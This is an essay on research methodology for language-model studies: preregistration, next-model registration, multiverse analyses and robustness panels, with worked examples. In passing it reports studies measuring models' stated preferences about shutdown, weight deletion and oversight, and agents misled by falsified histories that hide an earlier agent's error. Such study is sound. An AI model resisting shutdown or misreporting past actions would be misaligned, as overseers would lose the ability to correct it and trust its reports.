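Preregistering a study means claiming that the plan came before the results, but a date stamp shows only when the plan was registered. In a drug trial, other documents show when the results came in, because recruiting patients takes months and produces consent forms and invoices. An experiment on a language model may take minutes and cost pennies, so a researcher can run twenty-four variants in the morning, register the best one at lunch and run it again in the afternoon. If she uses the same prompts and the model always picks its most probable token, the "confirmatory" run will reproduce the morning's result almost exactly, including the luck that made that variant look best.

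Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who argue that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the expense of human experiments used to limit how many variants researchers could try, and that registration can partly restore that limit. She also notes that researchers now register meta-analyses, although re-analysing published studies costs almost nothing. Low cost makes it easier to try many variants, but also to repeat the chosen analysis on fresh prompts, which a date-stamped plan alone doesn't require.

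Better cryptography doesn't solve the problem either. A researcher can commit to a plan without revealing it by using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters:

1. She writes the plan and adds a long random string, so that nobody can guess the text and check the guess.
2. She computes the hash. Changing a single comma in the plan would produce a completely different one.
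3. She publishes the hash in a place where an independent party records the date.
4. After the study, she releases the plan, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

A match proves that the plan existed by that date and that nobody has altered it since. The researcher could still have run the experiment before that date, departed from the plan, or published hashes of, say, twenty plans and later revealed only the one that worked.

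Registries have some defences against this. According to *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026), the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and another, OSF, makes plans public after an embargo. A registry can't detect near-duplicates from hashes alone, because the hashes of two almost identical plans look unrelated. Hofman and colleagues suggest the simpler option of saving each form in the repository that holds the researchers' code. This also needs an independent date, because Git, the usual software for such repositories, takes the date of each entry from the researcher's own computer, and she can set it to anything.

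Carro and colleagues think that outside feedback discourages researchers from registering a study after collecting the data. If a reviewer or auditor requires even small changes to the plan, data that the researcher has secretly collected will no longer fit it. That is a serious obstacle in psychology, where she would need new participants, but with a language model she can make the changes and run everything again. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose their pilot work and to state that data collection hasn't begun. Researchers can lie on the form, but if they answer honestly, readers will learn, for example, that they tried fifteen prompts before choosing one.

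### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon propose a protocol that shows that the results came after the plan. It is for researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of texts. The researcher develops her prompts and settings on current models, registers them with a list of eligible model families, and runs the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. She can't have tuned her prompts to that model unless she works for the developer or had early access.

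The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for a third party to decide whether a new release qualifies. It can include a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, so that the researcher doesn't have to accept an unsuitable model. She also registers what counts as an invalid answer, and the rate of invalid answers at which she will abandon the model and wait for the next one.

To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with no effect to find. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the correct AI-generated share is presumably zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day has fewer calories about half the time. The team tried eleven configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted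 a configuration as a successful "hack" if the model using it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

They then checked whether each successful configuration also succeeded on the next model to be released. On the reviews, 17 of 23 (74%) failed, and on the diaries, 32 of 44 (73%) failed. These figures pool models released before and after the team registered its own study. The preregistered test covered only the seven configurations that had succeeded on the previous model, GPT 5.4. Six of them failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible release. A conventional 95% interval for that failure rate runs from 49% to 97%, and it may be too narrow because it treats the seven results as independent.

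The 73% also needs a baseline, because a configuration chosen at random would fail most of the time too. Thomas and colleagues publish scores for every model and configuration, so readers can calculate this baseline.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| All valid combinations of model and configuration that succeeded | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Successful ones that succeeded again on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

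On the reviews, a configuration that had worked on one model was about twice as likely as average to work on the next, but on the diaries it was hardly more likely than any other. The threshold for the diaries is so low that choosing between the days by tossing a coin would reach it in 31% of samples of 100 pairs. Most of these "hacks" therefore look like luck, which any fresh data would have removed. Thomas and colleagues say conventional significance would require a score of about 59%. Only two of the 184 combinations reached that, and neither did so again on the next model.

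False results can come from bias as well as luck. A prompt containing worked examples reached the diary threshold on 8 of the 17 models that gave valid answers to it, so it may introduce a bias that several models share. Researchers can reduce a shared bias only by checking the instrument against cases with known answers, not by waiting for a new model.

Thomas and colleagues also found that at least 60% of the false results failed to carry over even if the researcher deliberately registered the configuration that looked easiest to exploit. With models from only one company, the figure was at least 50%, although some of those samples were very small. When the team created real differences between the diary days, measurements with the next model detected them about as often as repeat measurements with the same model. Someone who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about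 ten days for the next eligible release.

Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the team's registration still gave a false result under at least one of the eleven configurations, and a researcher free to search could have found it.

The study also deviated slightly from its registration. GPT 5.4 came out shortly before registration, and the registered list of pilot models didn't include it. Thomas and colleagues say this doesn't affect the confirmatory analysis, but all seven configurations in that analysis had succeeded on GPT 5.4. The conclusion is the same with GPT 5.3, the previous release, because all five configurations that had succeeded on it also failed on Grok 4.20.

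The protocol doesn't transfer directly to research about a particular model, such as the GPT-2 study, because changing the model would change the estimand. In the diary task, the estimand concerns the diaries, and the model is only the instrument. The GPT-2 researcher could instead register a rule that selects her prompts using a future public random number, which some organisations publish at fixed times. Nobody could know in advance which prompts the rule would select, so she couldn't have used pilot runs to tune the analysis to that sample.

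### Three plans in practice

Three papers from 2026 show what researchers gain from such plans, and what the plans can cost them.

Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, tested a method for deciding when an AI agent should spend some of its limited actions on rechecking its stored notes. They registered a primary success rate, which covers all steps on which rechecking could matter, and a secondary one, which covers only steps on which the agent uses a note. The primary rate is better for comparing methods, because under the secondary rate methods that withhold different notes are scored on different steps. The same problem arises when an analyst drops refusals before comparing models.

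The paper reports that, on the primary rate, the new method beat every competitor that lacked access to the true answers, in every setting. On the secondary rate, it beat them whenever the limit on rechecking was tight enough to matter. The abstract claims success on both rates, so someone who read only the abstract could easily miss this difference.

Wu and colleagues also registered bands for interpreting their outcomes. When a paper states in advance which range of results counts as agreement, readers don't have to rely on an interpretation made afterwards. This is useful when a result could support two readings. In one registered test, every measured gain equalled or exceeded the gain their theory had forecast. They interpret the theory as a cautious lower bound, but someone who expected the forecasts to be too high as often as too low would call it biased.

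In the second paper, the estimand combines four conditions. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that take over a task in which an earlier agent has made a mistake. They gave the new agent one of four histories: the original one (O), the original with a neutral note added (N), the original with a truthful note about the mistake (T), or a falsified one in which the earlier agent seems to have acted correctly (F). The estimand is

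$$D = (T - N) - (F - O)$$

where each letter stands for the mean share of the remaining targets that the new agent gets right. The truthful note raised this share from 51% to 66%, and the falsified history lowered it from 50% to 44%, so $D$ is about 22 percentage points before rounding of the individual figures. The paper states that the team fixed this quantity before collecting the data. Four conditions allow six simple comparisons and many combinations, so the team would otherwise have had plenty to choose from.

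In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues tested whether a message reporting success helps more when the reported action took effect. Six of eight models met their criterion, a 97.5% confidence interval entirely above zero, and a seventh would have met it with a 95% interval. They report both counts and describe the remaining model, GPT-4o mini, as "unresolved" at either level. That is more accurate than saying the model showed no effect, because an interval that includes zero may also include a large effect.

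*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the third paper, reports four preregistered studies of a language model specialised in longevity research. The plan for the fourth study fixed the prompts, the scoring, the denominators and even the graphics card. The team was allowed to change the card and driver once before the first replication run, and did so. After any later change, the run had to stop. The plan also set a strict rule that if the team recorded a deviation, every claim in the study would become "descriptive only". The team recorded one, labelled D001, so the paper gives no confirmatory verdict for that study.

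This rule prevents researchers from deciding, after they have seen the results, that a deviation was harmless. But it treats a trivial deviation like a serious one, and researchers who know they will lose their main claim if they log any deviation have a reason not to log it. Carro and colleagues accept deviations that researchers disclose and explain, as does Vaccaro. As a compromise, researchers could define in the plan which deviations count as minor, such as a changed graphics card, and downgrade only the claims that a serious deviation affects.

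### Exploratory work, poor plans and Rubin's doubt

Much interpretability research has no hypothesis to register. Researchers patch every layer and look for whatever stands out. One student in Hofman and colleagues' study worried that preregistration would have ruled out his earlier analysis of transformer networks, then realised that the analysis had been exploratory and didn't need it. Carro and colleagues consider their own protocol counterproductive for purely exploratory work and for urgent or routine evaluations.

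Exploration becomes a problem when a paper reports its best result as a measurement. Patching 12 layers at 8 token positions gives 96 estimated effects. If the true effects were all equal and the errors were independent, the largest estimate would be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average. A researcher can explore on one set of prompts, register the activation she finds, and measure its effect on another set. For a small model, this last measurement may take only minutes. If she skips it, she can still publish the finding as a hypothesis.

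A more serious objection is that plans can be vague or ignored, and there is good evidence for this from psychology. In 2021, Aline Claesen and colleagues compared 27 preregistered studies with their plans. Only two had no deviations, one disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. The most common deviations were in the sample size, the exclusions and the statistical analysis, all of which a plan is supposed to settle in advance.

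The evidence that registration changes results is also mixed. Vaccaro cites several studies for the claim that preregistered research reports smaller effects and more null results. One of them, by Olmo van den Akker and colleagues, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones and found neither difference, although the preregistered studies had larger samples. Another, by Anne Scheel and colleagues, examined registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before there are results. Only 44% of these supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. Researchers may choose this format for riskier hypotheses, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Still, the contrast suggests that outside review and a promise to publish matter more than registering a dated plan. Two workshops at the machine-learning conference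 NeurIPS, in 2020 and 2021, tried this format, but it requires qualified reviewers for every plan.

Before registering a plan, a researcher can test it for vagueness by giving it and some pilot data to a colleague or an AI agent, and seeing whether they get the same number she does. If they don't, the plan is missing a decision. Checking afterwards whether she followed the plan is harder, and depends on reviewers willing to read both the plan and the paper.

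Researchers can also preregister a bad estimand. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that a preregistered metric can be a poor guide to success in practice. If the researcher in the worked calculation had registered the mean of ratios, she would have had to report that the patch restored 300% of the model's preference. A fallback for small denominators would have helped, and so would a reviewer who saw the plan before the results. If she noticed the mistake later, she could report the registered result alongside the better one and explain the change. Readers would then know what she originally meant to measure and could judge her reason for changing it.

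A single registered analysis is also somewhat arbitrary when many others are defensible. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of variants and a rule for combining them. She also argues, in reply to critics who associate preregistration with significance tests, that researchers can just as well register an estimand, a loss function or a decision threshold.

Rubin doubts that registration adds any credibility if researchers are open in other ways. In the 2020 paper that contains his argument about conditional inference, he says readers don't need to know the original plan if the researchers explain their reasons for the analysis, share their data and code, and show that the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses. Vaccaro objects that shared code reproduces only the analysis the researchers kept, and that busy reviewers seldom try the alternatives. Thomas and colleagues add that researchers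 can choose which robustness checks to report.

Rubin's conditions are easier to meet for open language models than for human participants, because anyone can download the model and run the analysis on new prompts. A successful rerun is better evidence about the size of an effect than any date stamp on a preregistration, but it can't show which question the researcher set out to answer. With enough new prompts of the same kinds, both the 0.50 and the 3.00 from the worked calculation would replicate, and only a record made before the results could show which one the researcher meant to measure.

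## How to report a robustness panel

Even with a preregistered estimand, other defensible analyses might have given a substantially different result. Researchers can check this with a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, and report the results in a robustness panel.

### From a list of choices to a multiverse

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, re-analysed the menstrual-cycle data of Durante and colleagues, whose definition of fertile days was one of Gelman and Loken's examples. Durante and colleagues had reported that fertility affects religious and political attitudes differently in single women and in women with partners. The re-analysis kept their statistical tests and changed only the steps that turn raw answers into a data set. For the second of the two surveys, with 502 women, the procedure was as follows:

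1. List the choices. There were five: which days count as fertile, how to predict the next period, who counts as single, whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates.
2. Justify each option. Where possible, Steegen and colleagues took the options from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, who had presumably considered them reasonable. The choices had 5, 3, 3, 3 and 2 options, which makes 270 combinations.
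3. Drop incoherent combinations. For example, it makes little sense to exclude women by the cycle length they reported while predicting their next period from a different, computed length. This step removed 60 combinations and left 210.
4. Run the same test on every remaining data set.
5. Display each result beside the choices that produced it.

The first survey allowed 120 coherent combinations. In that survey, Durante and colleagues had found an effect on religiosity with a p-value of .012, but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a p-value below .05. In the second survey, the share of significant results was 42% for religiosity, 49% for social attitudes, 46% for voting and 57% for campaign donations.

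The display in the last step helps to explain these percentages. One answer option on relationship status, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. The effect on social attitudes was significant in nearly every variant when Steegen and colleagues counted these women as single, and in none when they counted them as having a partner. Much of the uncertainty therefore came from one badly worded option, and clearer wording would have reduced the 210 combinations to 70.

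*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, recommends preregistering the list of variants and documenting which combinations were rejected and why. It also advises researchers to judge whole combinations, because two options can each be reasonable but work badly together. Its example is a strict rule for removing outliers that leaves too little data for a complex model.

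### Sorting the results and removing the effect

In 2020, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson published a related method called the specification curve. The analyst plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks under each one the options that produced it. The text version below shows the twelve ratios from the worked calculation that include all four prompts.

```
Result         0.63 0.66 0.74 0.75 0.87 0.90 0.90 0.94 0.99 2.90 2.92 3.00
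Headline        .    .    x    .    .    .    .    .    .    .    .    .
```

Logit           x    x    x    x    .    .    .    .    .    x    .    x
Probability     .    .    .    .    x    x    x    x    x    .    x    .

Patched/clean   x    x    .    .    .    x    .    x    x    x    .    .
Gap recovered   .    .    x    x    x    .    x    .    .    .    x    x

Ratio of means  .    x    x    .    .    .    x    x    .    .    .    .
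Mean of ratios  .    .    .    .    .    .    .    .    x    x    x    x
Median          x    .    .    x    x    x    .    .    .    .    .    .
```

The four highest results are all means of ratios. Among the rest, every probability result is higher than every logit result. A reader can see both patterns without knowing anything about prompt D.

The analyst can also test the curve as a whole. To allow for the correlation between variants, she compares the real curve with curves from data in which she has removed the effect:

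1. In an experiment, she shuffles the labels that show who received the treatment. Without random assignment, she can subtract the estimated effect from the outcome and resample the data.
2. She runs every variant on the altered data and records a summary of the curve, such as its median.
3. She repeats this several hundred times and counts how often the summary is at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the p-value for the whole curve.

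In the patching example, removing the effect means treating each prompt's change in logit difference as equally likely to be positive or negative. With four prompts, there are 16 possible patterns of signs. All four changes are positive in the real data, and that pattern produces the highest curve, so the p-value is 1/16, or about .06. Running 2,400 variants instead of 24 would not lower the p-value, because there would still be only four prompts.

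A small p-value counts against the hypothesis that the effect is absent from every variant, but it doesn't show that the headline estimate is the right size. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman question whether that hypothesis matches the conclusions researchers usually want to draw from a curve.

### What to put in the panel

A specification curve isn't enough by itself, because it omits the variants the researcher considered but didn't run and doesn't show when she chose the headline. The table lists what a panel should contain, with entries for the twenty-four ratios filled in as if she had registered the ratio of means on 2 March and named one half as the threshold of interest.

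| Item | Entry for the patching example |
|---|---|
| Headline estimate and the date it was fixed | 0.74; 2 March, before the first patched run |
| Uncertainty of the headline | Fieller's 95% set: every ratio above 0.49 or below −11.8 |
| Variants possible | 36 (three readouts, two formulas, three ways of averaging, two exclusion rules) |
| Dropped as incoherent | 6, which divide one log probability by another |
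| Coherent but not run | 6, which use log probability with the gap-recovered formula |
| Run and shown | 24 run, 24 shown |
| Range and median | 0.50 to 3.00; median 0.80 |
| Same sign as the headline | 24 of 24 |
| Above the threshold of one half | 23 of 24; the other is exactly 0.50 |
| Most influential choice | Aggregation: the mean of ratios turns 0.74 into 3.00 |
| Could not be computed | None |
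| Other estimates of the same estimand | 0.72 with a correction for bias; 0.67 to 0.86 when one prompt is left out |
| Variants with a different estimand | The other 23 ratios |

Some combinations of readout and formula are incoherent. On prompt A, the log-probability of the correct answer is −0.02 in the clean run and −0.05 in the patched run. Dividing the patched value by the clean one gives about 2.7 (using unrounded values), even though the patched run is worse. The log-probability readout does make sense with the gap-recovered formula.

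The sign is positive in all 24 variants, but six of them are ratios of probabilities, which cannot be negative. The researcher should count only the variants that could have disagreed, and report that the sign is positive in 18 out of 18. Claims that the result is above one half need similar care, because all 23 estimates compared with that threshold exceed it, but the headline estimate's uncertainty range includes values below it.

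To find the most influential choice, she can start from the headline and change one choice at a time. Switching to probabilities gives 0.90, switching to the patched/clean formula gives 0.66, excluding prompt D gives 0.67, and switching to the mean of ratios gives 3.00, so aggregation matters most. But if she excludes D first, aggregation changes the result by at most 0.08, and the readout matters most, changing it from 0.67 to 0.79. The effect of one choice can depend on another, so she should say which variant she started from.

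The last two rows are the most important for interpretation. The other 23 ratios estimate different quantities, so none of them tests whether 0.74 is a good estimate of her ratio of means. For that, she needs other estimates of the same ratio. One is the jackknife, which recalculates the ratio with each prompt left out in turn and uses the average change to correct for the ratio's small-sample bias. It gives 0.72. The four leave-one-out ratios range from 0.67 to 0.86, so with only four prompts, the estimate depends noticeably on single prompts.

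The row for variants that couldn't be computed is empty here, but it matters in larger studies. A model-fitting procedure may fail mainly on data that show no clear effect. If the researcher leaves those failures out, the results will look more consistent across variants than they are.

### A published panel on AI preferences

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reports a panel that contains many of these items. Several research groups have asked language models about their preferences, such as whether they would accept being shut down, and have reached conflicting conclusions. Their studies used different models, outcomes and wording, so nobody could tell which difference mattered. Hung kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the format of the prompt (the "instrument").

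The study covered eight models and 15 outcomes, including shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, repetitive work and human oversight. It used five instruments:

- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a "ramp" on which the model collects points until the stated cost becomes too high, with the cost given in numbers
- the same kind of ramp with the cost described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
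- a request that the model predict its own next choice.

With five repeats, this design calls for 3,000 scores. Hung standardised the scores within each combination of model and instrument, then divided their variance into components. One component, $\sigma^2_{MO}$, measures how far models differ in their preferences among the outcomes in a way that all the instruments share. Another, $\sigma^2_{MIO}$, measures the differences between models that change with the instrument. The headline estimate is the instrument-dependent share of the two:

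$$\frac{\sigma^2_{MIO}}{\sigma^2_{MIO} + \sigma^2_{MO}} = \frac{0.1963}{0.1963 + 0.0279} = 0.876$$

Noise would keep this share above zero even if the instruments had no effect, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences that determined its answers on every instrument. The simulated share averaged 0.278, with a 95th percentile of 0.365 and a maximum of 0.442.

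Before the main run began on 12 August 2026, he committed several rules to the study's repository. The headline estimate would cover all 15 outcomes, and a companion estimate covering 11 would always appear beside it. The other four were doubtful because the verbal ramp varied their probability, delay, duration or number instead of their intensity. If the headline estimate fell within the range of the simulations, he would report a null result. He states that these records are not a public preregistration with a third party, so readers have to trust the repository's dates.

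The table shows the headline and the thirteen recomputations.

| Analysis | Number | Instrument-dependent share |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: five models, five instruments, 15 outcomes | – | 0.876 |
| Companion estimate with 11 outcomes, fixed in advance | 1 | 0.777 |
| One instrument left out | 5 | 0.813 to 0.934 |
| One model left out | 5 | 0.784 to 0.925 |
| Answers recovered from the first line of replies that were cut off | 1 | 0.879 |
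| Logistic curve used to find where a model stops on the ramps | 1 | 0.909 |

The headline estimate covers only five of the eight models because the method needs a score in every cell, and 158 of the 3,000 were missing. Hung dropped the three models with gaps, as his rules required. Hermes often reached the limit on reply length and lost 30.4% of its cells. Claude lost 10.4%, and on the exchange-rate question it answered zero to every item that could be scored. By subtraction, Llama lost only about five of its 375 cells, but Hung had to drop it too. The estimate therefore describes models that answer this kind of question readily.

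The logistic variant shows why the panel should include failures. A logistic curve has no defined stopping point if the model never stops collecting points, so this variant lost 30% of the cells, two instruments, and as many models as the headline analysis did. Hung treats the variant's 0.909 as indicating direction, not as a matched comparison.

The results range from 0.777 to 0.934, and all thirteen are above 0.365. Removing four outcomes moved the estimate furthest and also changed the estimand, because the result then describes a different set of outcomes. The ten leave-one-out results mostly re-estimate the same quantity with less data, since the method treats the models and instruments as samples from larger populations. Hung plots these results but gives only their ranges as numbers, so readers can't calculate the median.

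The comparison with 0.365 is only approximate for twelve of the thirteen recomputations. Hung warns that the simulated values apply only to a study of the same dimensions, and these twelve have fewer models, instruments or outcomes, so each should have had its own simulations. Running them probably wouldn't change the conclusion, because the lowest result is still far above the highest simulated value.

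The range of the panel is not a confidence interval, and Hung doesn't report one. A rough calculation from his variance components, assuming normal errors, gives a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.99 for the headline figure, which is wider than the spread of the thirteen recomputations. Similarly, when METR compared its sources of uncertainty, the selection of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve.

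None of the panel's thirteen recomputations changes the standardisation or the denominator either, and both choices could matter. The headline figure of 87.6% is the instrument effect divided by the variance that distinguishes models, which is only about 21% of the total. Divided by the total variance, the same effect is 18.6%. The smaller denominator suits Hung's question of whether a difference between models would survive a change of instrument. But someone who reads that 87.6% of the signal depends on the instrument could easily think he meant 87.6% of everything measured.

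Averaging over outcomes hides larger differences than any in the panel. When Hung analysed each outcome separately, the share was 0.235 for human oversight and 1.000 for four outcomes, including the deletion of weights. A claim about how models differ in their attitude to oversight could therefore still hold with a different instrument, though most of the other claims would not.

### Variants that are not equivalent

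The main criticism of multiverse analysis is that it treats good and bad analyses alike. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) show in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* how this can hide a real effect. They simulated 300 people in whom inflammation directly increased depression, with a standardised effect of 0.20. Four blood markers measured inflammation, one of them badly. They combined 19 ways of using the markers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, giving 1,216 variants. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% were significant, some of them in the wrong direction.

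The biggest problem was controlling for fatigue, which half of the variants did. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue. Among equally tired people, those with less inflammation tend to be more depressed, because something else must explain their tiredness. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a negative association that offsets the real effect.

When Del Giudice and Gangestad kept only the options they had no principled reason to rank, six variants remained. All six gave significant estimates, between 0.14 and 0.16. The estimates are below 0.20 because the markers measure inflammation imperfectly.

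They describe three ways in which variants can fail to be equivalent, and all three occur in studies of AI models:

- The variants measure the concept with different accuracy, as logit differences and probabilities near 100% do.
- They estimate different effects, as the ratio of means and the mean of ratios do.
- They differ in precision. One exclusion rule may keep 900 prompts and another 40.

Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend putting variants in the same multiverse only if there are good reasons to consider them equivalent. If one option is clearly better, the researcher should drop the others or report them separately. If she can't tell whether the options are equivalent, she should run separate multiverses and treat them as exploratory. They also advise readers not to assume that six variants are too few. With five two-way choices, each with one better option, only one of the 32 combinations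 uses the better option every time, so the median result mostly reflects inferior analyses.

The panel described above addresses this criticism by listing changes of estimand separately, but it doesn't always produce a single answer. Del Giudice and Gangestad imagine a researcher who doesn't know whether fatigue is a consequence of depression or one of its causes. She needs a second set of six variants that control for fatigue, and those estimates run from −0.04 to 0.01. The two theories predict the same pattern of correlations, so she can't tell from her data which set is right. She should report both and say what evidence would decide between them.

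How strictly to choose the variants in a panel depends on its purpose. Short and colleagues distinguish defensible variants, each of which could pass peer review alone, from those that are also equivalent. They think a broad set of defensible variants can be appropriate for investigating why published studies disagree. To test one particular claim, the researcher needs the narrower set of equivalent variants. Rohrer and colleagues point out that she could still decide which variants are equivalent after seeing which ones support her claim, so she should record that classification when she registers the headline.

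### Near-duplicates

A panel can show strong agreement just because it contains many versions of the same analysis. Rohrer and colleagues discuss the related temptation to treat the most common result as the most probable one. The number of variants that give a result depends on which variants the researcher included, so it is weak evidence of whether the result is correct.

For example, the patching panel omits six log-probability variants, with values of 0.88 (twice), 0.91, 0.93, 0.96 and 2.61. Adding them would leave the range unchanged but raise the median from 0.80 to 0.86, with no new observations. The researcher could avoid this shift by reporting a separate median for each readout. The medians are 0.67 for the logit difference and 0.86 for the probability, and adding log-probability as a third readout would change neither.

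Two of Hung's instruments, the forced choice and the model's prediction of its own choice, are also near-duplicates. Their average profiles across the outcomes were almost identical (r = 0.99), and he suggests treating them as one instrument. The two ramps also agreed closely (r = 0.86). When he leaves out one member of such a pair, the other stays in, so the recomputation is a weak test. Leaving out both at once would be more informative.

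It also helps to compare the curve with curves computed from data with the effect removed. Near-duplicate variants remain near-duplicates in the altered data, so the p-value from this comparison accounts for their similarity, although the count of agreeing variants still doesn't.

### Who chooses the variants?

A researcher can select a panel as easily as a single result, by adding variants she expects to agree with the headline result, leaving out awkward ones, or dropping the whole panel if it looks bad. Two *specification curves* for teenagers' use of digital technology show how much the choice of variants can matter. According to Rohrer and colleagues, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran one on three data sets and concluded that any association with well-being was small. Jean Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of their choices, ran their own curve on the same data, and found a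 substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

That disagreement was partly about the estimand, since technology use in general isn't the same as social media use by girls. When the estimand is fixed, the best protection is to register the list of variants with the headline and publish the code, so that critics can add their own. A researcher who thinks of another variant later can include it and label it as a later addition.

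She can also let other people propose the variants. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) sets out a procedure for this and tries it on data from a project on how related words affect reading in many languages. Crowdsourcing prevents one researcher from controlling the list, but specialists who share the same training may all overlook the same option. AI agents have the same problem, so an m-value depends on which agents supplied the comparison.

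### When one analysis is better

If one option is clearly the best, results from the others are uninformative, as Steegen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, METR's time horizons from before its software correction don't belong in a range of variants.

A precise estimand often settles more analysis choices than researchers expect. Rohrer and colleagues describe the sociologist Katrin Auspurg's critique of a set of very large multiverse analyses in political science. After she chose a clear estimand, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation in results. She argues for running a few thoughtful models instead of billions of regressions.

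The patching researcher can likewise report 0.74, its uncertainty, and the few other estimates of the same quantity. The remaining 23 ratios can go in an appendix for readers with other questions.

A longer panel is more useful when nobody fixed the analysis in advance, or when several options remain with no good reason to prefer one. Steegen and colleagues faced this with the fertility data. Preregistering one definition of fertile days would not have shown readers what results the other definitions gave.

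A robustness panel cannot reveal an error that all its variants share. Hung sent every prompt in one language, through one service, in a single 102-minute run. If any of those conditions distorted the answers, all thirteen recomputations would contain the same distortion, and only new data collected under different conditions could reveal it.
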